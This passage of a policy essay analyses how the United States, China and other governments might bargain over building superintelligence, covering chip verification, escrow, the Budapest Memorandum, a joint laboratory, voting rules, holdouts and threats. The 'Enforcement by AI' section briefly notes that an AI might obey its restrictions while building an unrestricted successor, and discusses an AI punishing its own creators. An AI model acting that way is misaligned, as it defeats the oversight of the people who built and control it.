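In late 2026, inspectors could probably find large data centres but not small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites with at least 10,000 H100 chips or their equivalent, because these need unusual cooling equipment, whereas a site with 100 fits in a shipping container. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, and about a million might stay unaccounted for even after more work. A state that tried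 hard might hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. At typical efficiency, 10,000 H100s would need about three days to complete the largest training run that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips they had found were doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a way to record the data going in and out of a data centre, but describes AI verification as a new field. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls to try out verification. Officials already inspect chips on site, which is intrusive, and they could estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a trusted server.

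Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that perfect verification is impossible and that it would be enough for cheating to carry serious risks and penalties. Wagman, who has worked on international controls against money laundering, would have the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. When the signs appeared, specified work would slow or stop. But someone has to penalize cheating, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how governments should respond to a violation.

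Washington and Beijing have so far agreed mainly to talk. In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, American officials said that both leaders wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Academic work has gone somewhat further. In November a group that included Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on what the two countries could check about each other's AI and the limits of those checks.

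### Renegotiating in stages

A shorter agreement commits each party to less. Forethought suggests that the United States and China might first divide only the resources they expect to use within 20 years, and negotiate the rest near the end of that period. It cites as a precedent the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be.

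The Antarctic Treaty has lasted well. No government asked for a review when it became possible in 1991, and that year the members agreed to ban mining. But none of them had become strong enough to take Antarctica from the others, and mining there would have been expensive.

Superintelligence could change the balance of power considerably before the parties renegotiated. If the United States by then had a 99 per cent chance of winning, it would demand at least 91 per cent of the resources, even if the first agreement had split them equally. Both countries would expect this and might race to be ahead on the renewal date. Frequent small adjustments would give them less reason to race than one large renegotiation, but would also create more points at which the deal could collapse.

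### Paying before the balance changes

A builder can avoid some of these difficulties by compensating the objector while the objector can still refuse. Fearon notes that a rising state may want to give away some sources of its new strength so that its rivals have less reason to attack. European powers once did something similar when one of them gained territory and let the others take some as compensation.

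A builder of superintelligence could hand over cash, chips or part-ownership of data centres on the objector's soil before the launch. The objector would then hold something of value whatever the builder did later. However, the builder may not be able to afford a fair price that early, given the earlier figure of $820 trillion for a 1 per cent risk. A state that had gained a decisive advantage could also take the assets back.

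A payment that makes the recipient stronger can also prevent a bargain, because the payer may fear that the recipient will use that strength against it. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more. War followed, although both countries wanted to avoid it. An American government might likewise refuse to place advanced chips in China as security for a promise, for fear that China would use them to take the lead.

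Patell and Guest consider putting the security in *escrow* instead. An independent party would hold valuable American assets, and the United States would lose them if it attacked. If the United States got them back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to attack, so Patell and Guest suggest keeping AI chips permanently in a country where the United States has little control. American companies could still use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them after an attack.

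It is hard to say how large the deposit would need to be. A sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country with superintelligence, so Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. The United States might also take the assets back by force, but it would have to strike the host and its main target at the same moment, before the host could destroy the assets. That is harder than attacking one country.

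### Promises to Ukraine

The 1994 Budapest Memorandum is an example of a weaker party accepting promises in return for giving up a source of power. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, the third-largest arsenal in the world. It agreed to give them up and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the memorandum, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it.

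Ukraine sent the last warheads to Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The memorandum gave Ukraine little recourse. Its signatories had promised to consult one another if a dispute arose, but Russia stayed away when Ukraine asked for talks in 2014. They had also promised to seek help from the UN Security Council if anyone used or threatened to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, but Russia has a veto there. The United States and Britain had offered "assurances", a word American negotiators chose so that the United States would have no duty to defend Ukraine. Both countries later sent weapons and imposed sanctions, but the memorandum didn't require them to.

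Ukraine received what the other countries could deliver at the time. Russia supplied fuel for its nuclear power stations, and the United States helped pay for dismantling the missiles. But Russia later broke the promise that it had to go on keeping after the warheads were gone.

It isn't clear that Ukraine would have done better by refusing. Moscow controlled the launch codes, the weapons were expensive to maintain, and keeping them would have isolated a poor new country. The promises about its borders also held for almost 20 years. A country that closed its AI laboratories in return for similar promises might be worse off than Ukraine if they were broken. Ukraine could still resist with its own army and other countries' weapons, but these might be of little use against a state with superintelligence.

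### Enforcement by AI

If no government can punish a country that has superintelligence, perhaps AI could. Forethought imagines each side authorizing an AI system to retaliate in proportion to any violation, even when its government would rather back down. The Soviet Union built a crude version called Dead Hand, which could launch nuclear missiles if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Each country could also install an AI that would damage its own side if its government broke the deal. More ambitiously, the United States and China could jointly build a military force run by AI systems bound to uphold the agreement.

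People have always worried that someone would take control of a human police force on this scale. Forethought hopes that two countries could design an AI force together and check that nobody had tampered with it. But Patell and Guest point out that developers can't yet make AI reliably refuse particular requests, and that anyone with a copy of a model's internal settings can cheaply undo much of its training. An AI might also obey its restrictions while helping to build a successor that had none. If the restrictions were permanent, people might be unable to correct an AI whose instructions turned out to be wrong.

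Objectors who would not trust an AI to judge whether a contract's terms had been met would be unlikely to want two governments to arm an AI and tell it to disobey those governments.

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a public agreement among governments and companies that anyone who breaks a treaty on superintelligence should lose more than they gained by breaking it. This would need no new machinery. A future superintelligence would probably learn of the agreement from its training data. If it shared ordinary human ideas about treachery, it might refuse to reward its creators for cheating, or punish them. Anyone thinking of cheating would have to worry about this beforehand.

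Manheim accepts that an AI might care only about its creators' wishes, but thinks they would be foolish to build one, since it would be openly untrustworthy. That seems optimistic, because a government that intended to cheat would have good reason to want an AI that put the government's orders first. Still, governments as cautious as those in Forethought's model would need to fear only about an 8 per cent chance of losing nearly everything. The parties would give up little by making the agreement, so it may be worth having even though Manheim expects it to change incentives only at the margin.

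### Building it together

Another approach is to prevent either country from getting ahead. A leading AI model is software, so the country that has it could easily give its rival a copy. But a promise to share isn't credible, because a country could secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) therefore propose that the two governments create a single laboratory and keep it ahead of all others.

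The laboratory might merge companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek and hire the best researchers from both countries. Each government would put its AI investment into the laboratory and receive a version of the same model adapted to its own politics. The two governments would also each get roughly half of the computing power for running the models, since a country with 10,000 times as much could run 10,000 times as many copies. If this worked, both countries would grow stronger together, and the shift in power that makes bargains fail in Powell's model would not occur.

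Goldstein and Salib prefer this to mutual restraint because AI has so many peaceful uses. Countries that give up nuclear weapons can spend the money on something else, but countries that give up frontier AI also give up the cures and economic growth it could bring. Plan A would reply that AI short of superintelligence could supply much of both.

The joint laboratory would make secret cheating less attractive, since a hidden project would have to overtake the best-funded one in the world, but cheating would still be possible. Researchers could take what they had learned to a secret project at home, and either government could seize the machines on its territory or quietly build more. The equal split of computing power would need the same inspections as any other deal.

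The proposal also does more for a government that fears losing the race than for an objector who fears superintelligence itself. Goldstein and Salib expect the laboratory to be more careful because neither country would have to hurry. But like MacAskill's joint project, the laboratory might well build superintelligence sooner. Other governments would then face two countries with superintelligence, and would have to trust both to share the benefits.

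## Holdouts, threats and parties without bargaining power

A joint American and Chinese laboratory would leave more than 190 other governments to live with whatever the two countries agreed. Including those governments in the bargain would be fairer, but it would also change how bargaining works, because once there are three parties, any two can make a deal that leaves out the third.

### Dividing by majority

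Suppose A, B and C have 100 units to divide, and any two of them can settle the division. A and B agree to take 50 each. C, who has nothing, offers B 60 and keeps 40. A then offers C 50 and takes the other 50, which leaves B with nothing and a reason to make a new offer. Any division can be overturned this way, because at least one party must hold some of the units, and the other two can agree to take those units and share them. Even an equal three-way split can be overturned, because A and B can take C's share and have 50 each.

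*Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, a chapter of the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, applies a similar game to road repairs. Three people start with a third of the money each. Two of them vote to tax away all the money and repair only their own roads, although the repairs are worth just five-sixths of what they cost. If the total is 100, those two end up with about 42 each instead of 33, and the third person has nothing. The third person can prevent the waste by paying the other two not to do the repairs. But those two will want to end up with at least the 83 they would get from the repairs, so the third person keeps at most 17, half of their original share.

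A yes-or-no vote does not have this instability. As *Complexities of Majority Voting* explains, one of two options always wins a majority unless they tie, but with three options the majorities can run in a circle. Suppose three equal blocs rank the choices on superintelligence like this:

| Bloc | Favourite | Next best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | Build now | Build under conditions | Never build |
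| Cautious builders | Build under conditions | Never build | Build now |
| Opponents | Never build | Build now | Build under conditions |

The opponents might rank conditional development last because they expect it to give two governments permanent control of the technology. One majority then prefers building now to conditional development, another prefers conditional development to a ban, and a third prefers a ban to building now. Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. The assembly builds now if it first votes between conditional development and a ban and then puts the winner against building now, but it adopts a ban if it first votes between building now and conditional development and then puts the winner against a ban.

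Adding more terms makes this worse. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in the 1970s that when proposals differ in several respects, such as the launch date, the safeguards and the payments, a chain of majority votes can usually lead from any proposal to any other. *The Banks Set and the Uncovered Set in Budget Allocation Problems* states this result but warns against concluding from it that majority decisions are unpredictable. Voting on a package of terms creates room for compromise, but for every package, there may be another that a majority prefers.

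Groups of real people do reach agreements. In an experiment by Tremewan and Vanberg, three people bargained over money with no fixed order of proposals and votes, and most games under majority rule ended with two of them sharing the money. But the game ended once players agreed, whereas governments can reopen a treaty.

Coalitions can also break up a deal that nobody votes on. Tomasik notes that when more than two factions compete, a subgroup may leave a compromise even if every faction prefers it to fighting alone. Suppose cooperation among the United States, China and Europe is worth 100, and any two of them could get 80 without the third. Keeping every pair in the deal would require giving each pair at least 80, which takes a total of at least 120, so under any division of 100 some pair could do better by leaving. If a pair could get only 60, an equal split would hold because each pair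 would already receive about 67.

### Requiring everyone's consent

In 1896, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that parliament vote on each item of spending together with the taxes to pay for it. Approval would require near-unanimity, so that a majority could no longer make other people pay for its projects.

Buchanan and Tullock develop the idea in Econlib's *The Rule of Unanimity*. They compare a majority that harms a minority without compensation to a factory that covers its neighbours in smoke. If everyone has to consent, the people who gain from a decision must compensate those who lose until they agree. Under this rule, A and B could not take C's share, and builders could not launch superintelligence until they had satisfied every objector with a vote.

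The drawback is the *holdout*, a party that withholds its consent to extract better terms. In Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock point out that under unanimity each party's consent is worth the entire surplus to the group, so each has a reason to hide how much it wants the deal. The cost of reaching agreement probably rises at an increasing rate as the group grows. If 200 governments each held out for 1 per cent of the surplus, their demands would total twice the surplus.

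Miller and Vanberg tested this with Oxford students in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*. Groups of three divided £20, and the money shrank by a tenth each time a proposal failed. Individual students were more likely to reject an offer when everyone had to agree, so these groups lost more money to delay. But they also divided the money more equally, and everyone got some. Another experiment, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found that opening proposals failed more often under unanimity and in larger groups.

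Delay can be useful, though. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) considers groups whose surplus may grow if they wait. Under majority rule, people may settle too early because they fear that a later coalition will exclude them. Under unanimity nobody has that fear, and a laboratory experiment supported the prediction that only majority rule causes this kind of haste. Safety research could also increase the surplus from a deal on superintelligence. If a majority of governments could approve a launch, some might support an early one just to secure their share.

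Buchanan and Tullock's example of a compromise is a rule in some American towns that a zoning change fails only if a fifth of the affected property owners protest. An owner who holds out for more money risks getting none, because the developer may not need that owner's consent. With 200 governments, the same rule would let a deal go ahead despite as many as 39 refusals. Most holdouts would lose their leverage, but so would any of the 39 that sincerely objected to the deal.

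The parties could also bargain in smaller steps. Econlib's chapter argues that people haggle less when each decision has less at stake, which is one reason shoppers rarely haggle over a loaf of bread. Developing superintelligence in stages would reduce haggling in the same way, as long as the extra stages did not give holdouts too many new opportunities.

People might unanimously agree to accept less than unanimity for later decisions. Essential Scholars (2023) summarise Buchanan's view that everyone should consent to the constitution, which may then allow smaller majorities to decide particular policies. A person who expects to win some votes and lose others may accept this to avoid endless bargaining. Like the usual defence of the Kaldor–Hicks test, this assumes that losses even out over a long series of decisions. A launch that killed everyone would leave no later decisions to offset the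 loss.

Buchanan and Tullock see a further difficulty in divided societies, where near-unanimity is hardest to seek but people fear too much for their lives and property to accept anything less. They advise deciding fewer things collectively. Governments can't follow that advice on superintelligence, because a launch by one country would affect all the others.

### What consent is really worth

A party can gain by holding out because nobody else knows what it would accept. Suppose a builder wants a government's consent to a launch. Consent is worth between nothing and $100 billion to the builder, and giving it would cost the government between nothing and $100 billion. Every amount is equally likely, and each side knows only its own. A deal is worthwhile whenever the builder's value is higher than the government's cost. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite,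 1983) proves that no bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile deal if both sides are free to refuse and nobody outside contributes money.

In one simple procedure, each side names a price, and if the builder's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In the equilibrium the paper describes, a government with a true cost of $30 billion asks for $45 billion, and a builder who values consent at $50 billion offers about $42 billion. The offer is below the asking price, so they make no deal, even though one would have left them $20 billion better off in total.

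A different procedure could make both sides honest. It would charge the builder the government's stated cost of $30 billion and pay the government the builder's stated value of $50 billion. Neither side could improve its price by lying, because that price would depend only on what the other side said. But a third party would have to supply the missing $20 billion. Over all possible values and costs, the average shortfall is about $17 billion, which equals the average gain from making every worthwhile deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no procedure can secure all these deals with a smaller average subsidy.

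Without a subsidy, the best procedure in this example produces a deal only when the builder's value exceeds the government's cost by at least $25 billion. About 44 per cent of worthwhile deals fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the parties lose only about 16 per cent of the total gain.

A treaty could instead fix the price of consent. At $50 billion, each side would say yes or no, and together they would get three-quarters of the possible gain. McAfee's *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (2007) shows that when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, the parties lose at most half the possible gain to private information. But Segal-Halevi and Hassidim's *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (2017) proves that the problem returns when the parties trade several units or several kinds of goods. An agreement on superintelligence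 might cover money, chips, safeguards and delay.

A government that would accept $5 billion has a reason to claim that its citizens are terrified, since this could win it a larger payment and no inspector can measure their terror. Such exaggeration also hurts sincere objectors, because a builder who has met enough bluffers may assume that anyone who refuses money is holding out for more.

The builder could test a government's claim to fear a catastrophe by offering stronger safeguards instead of cash, since a government that was only pretending would not value the safeguards much. The test is unreliable, though, because a government that truly fears a catastrophe may still prefer cash to safeguards that mostly benefit other countries.

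### Staying outside the agreement

A government can also benefit by not taking part, because if other countries pay for restraint, it enjoys the lower risk without giving anything up. In the early 1990s, the economist Scott Barrett and, separately, the economists Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco studied how many countries would join an environmental treaty if they could benefit from it without joining. They found that the number is often small.

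The argument uses an example of ten identical countries. Each country that holds back gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1, but loses 3.5 by doing so. No country would do this alone. If four hold back together, each gains 4 and loses 3.5, so cooperation is just worthwhile, and if one left, the other three would stop too. A group of five doesn't last, because a country that left would still gain 4 from the remaining members and lose nothing, while staying would bring it a net gain of only 1.5.

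| Cost of restraint per country | Total gain if all ten join | Countries that join | Total gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 85 | 2 | 17 |
| 3.5 | 65 | 4 | 26 |
| 8.5 | 15 | 9 | 13.5 |

Barrett's best-known result is that nearly everyone joins an agreement only when cooperation achieves little. When there is much to gain, a few members find it worth continuing by themselves, so everyone else can stay out and rely on them.

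Carraro and Siniscalco conclude that side payments can enlarge a coalition only if some members commit themselves to staying. At a cost of 3.5, the four members would gain 4 in total if a fifth country joined, and they would need to pay it only 2.5. But once it had joined, each of the original four would do better to leave.

A treaty can also take effect only once a certain number of countries have joined. If the threshold in the example were all ten, each country would know that staying out meant no treaty, and would join for a gain of 6.5. But each would also have a veto, so the problem of holdouts would return. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only if countries responsible for 55 per cent of rich countries' 1990 emissions ratified it. After the United States refused, the protocol needed Russia, which ratified in 2004, some months after the European Union agreed to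 back Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. A threshold also works only if the other countries would really give up the treaty when it wasn't met, but nine willing countries could still gain 5.5 each by going ahead without the tenth.

Penalties for outsiders avoid that difficulty. In the example, a trade penalty of more than 2.5 on each country that stayed out would make full membership stable. The ozone treaty's trade restrictions worked this way.

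With superintelligence, unlike pollution, one country that goes ahead can undo the restraint of all the others. A treaty's success therefore depends much more on including the few countries that could build superintelligence than on having many members. This makes the negotiations smaller, but it also gives each of those countries an extremely valuable veto.

### Being paid to stop a threat

A bargainer can gain by threatening to make a failure to agree worse for everyone. In the earlier example, the builder and the objector had 150 to share and fallbacks of 60 and 40, so splitting the surplus equally gave them 85 and 65. Suppose the builder threatens to launch in haste, without safeguards, if the talks fail. This would lower the builder's fallback to 50 and the objector's to 10. An equal split of the surplus would now give the builder 95 and the objector 55. Under this formula, a credible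 threat helps the side that makes it whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more.

MacAskill and Moorhouse regard threats as the main danger to their hopes for moral trade. In an example from their Forethought essay, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice, whereas ordinary trade leaves both sides glad they met.

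Only a few people need to carry out their threats for the damage to outweigh the gains from trade. On many moral views, bad things count for more than good things or take fewer resources to produce. Suppose that, out of 100 units of resources, 99 go to things worth 1 point per unit and 1 goes to carrying out threats that do 100 points of harm. The good comes to 99 points and the harm to 100, so the world is slightly worse than an empty one. Even if everyone gives in and nobody carries out a threat, people with better values may end up with less, because they are less willing to threaten others.

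MacAskill and Moorhouse have not studied threats closely, and they note that researchers hesitate to publish on the subject because learning about threats may encourage people to make them. They think society should try hard to prevent threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifices, but they are not sure that a legal system that prevented them would be stable or acceptable to everyone.

With superintelligence, it would be hard to say what counts as a threat. A company that says "pay us or we will build it" is extorting money if it started the project only to be paid. If it had planned to build for profit anyway, it is asking for compensation for what it would give up. An objector might not care about the difference, since the danger is the same either way, but paying extortionists attracts more of them. A treaty could limit payments to projects that existed before negotiations began,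 though companies that expected a treaty might start projects early to qualify.

A ban on all threats would also go too far. Plan A relies on each country's ability to destroy the other's data centres, and trade penalties are threats too. These threats differ from extortion because they enforce terms the parties have already accepted. But a threat is credible only if there is some chance its maker will carry it out, and a retaliation system can be triggered by mistake.

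AI systems that negotiate for people might reduce the harm from such failures. Tobias Baumann, who researches how to reduce future suffering, proposed in 2018 that designers give an AI a *surrogate goal*, an extra aim such as preventing the existence of some harmless object. A blackmailer would then threaten to create the object instead of threatening to hurt people, and carrying out the threat would harm no one. For this to work, the blackmailer would have to believe that the AI cared about the object. The AI would also have to give in no more readily than before, or it would attract more threats.

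### Those with little or no power

Bargains favour the strong even when nobody makes threats, as in Tomasik's dispute over wild animals. He thinks this is unavoidable, even among people who privately value everyone's interests equally.

Weighting a compromise by power can have good results. Tomasik imagines a farmer who still believes in slavery and does not want to change his mind. A power-weighted compromise would be more than 99 per cent against slavery, because almost all the power is now on that side. The same example also shows what is wrong with the principle, because such a compromise protected slaveholders when they were strong. In 1787, the delegates who wrote the US Constitution agreed to count three-fifths of the enslaved population when allocating seats in Congress. This gave the slave states extra seats without giving enslaved people a vote. Both groups of delegates preferred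 the deal to having no union, so it was a Pareto improvement judged by their own preferences.

Tomasik could reply that he is describing which agreements powerful parties will sign, and that an unenforceable principle of fairness won't change their minds. He is probably right about any single negotiation. But laws, elections and campaigns help determine how much power each party has in the next negotiation, and people can influence all three for moral reasons.

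Weak parties can also have something to offer. Tomasik extends his example of paperclip and staple makers by supposing that someone invents a staple with room for a paperclip inside. The staple-maker can now ask for more than its third of the resources, because it can produce paperclips while giving up little. Similarly, a poor country might offer a neutral site for data centres that both the United States and China want to be able to monitor.

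Future people and animals have nothing to bargain with, so they get only what some party to the bargain will make concessions for on their behalf. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that past moral progress often came from oppressed groups that protested and organised, which chickens cannot do. By 2025, people were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. A minority who cared about animals or digital minds might be able to secure better treatment for them with small concessions, but these would come out of that minority's own share.

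One correction is to guarantee everyone a minimum share. Forethought's essay recommends this for the many moral views that need few resources. If 100 such views each received 0.01 per cent, together they would receive 1 per cent. Powerful parties might agree to this because they would give up little, or because they aren't sure of staying powerful. The second reason is strongest before anyone knows who will win. But a minimum share would not protect the poor from the launch itself, and somebody would have to enforce it afterwards.

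Another option is to appoint representatives for those who can't attend. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but cannot block a decision. A representative with only those powers at talks on superintelligence would depend on the goodwill of the other parties. A veto would allow the representative to protect the absent but also to hold out, and the people represented could never object to how the representative used it.

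### Decisions that need a rule

The most important question to settle before bargaining begins is what happens if it fails. Liberty Fund (2015), in a critical discussion of Buchanan and Tullock, points out that unanimity protects people only if the acts in question are forbidden until everyone allows them. Requiring unanimous consent favours whichever side already has the default. One objector can stop superintelligence from being built if building is forbidden by default, while one builder can stop a ban if building is permitted.

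A rule must also set how many parties have to agree, the order in which they consider proposals, and what they may not trade or threaten. The parties could negotiate these points too, but they would need a procedure for doing so. Even after they reach a bargain, the world can't both launch and wait, so someone must have the authority to decide on a particular day whether the agreed conditions for a launch have been met.

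Bargaining can't settle who takes part, because the people negotiating that question would already have chosen themselves. Any rule favours somebody. One seat per country gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same voice as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Seats in proportion to population would give China and India together over a third of the total. If only countries able to build superintelligence took part, the talks would be short, but nearly everyone exposed to the danger would be absent. Britain wants to agree the Manchester Compact through the G20, whose members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Kenya would have to rely on the African Union to represent it, and New Zealand could take part only if invited.
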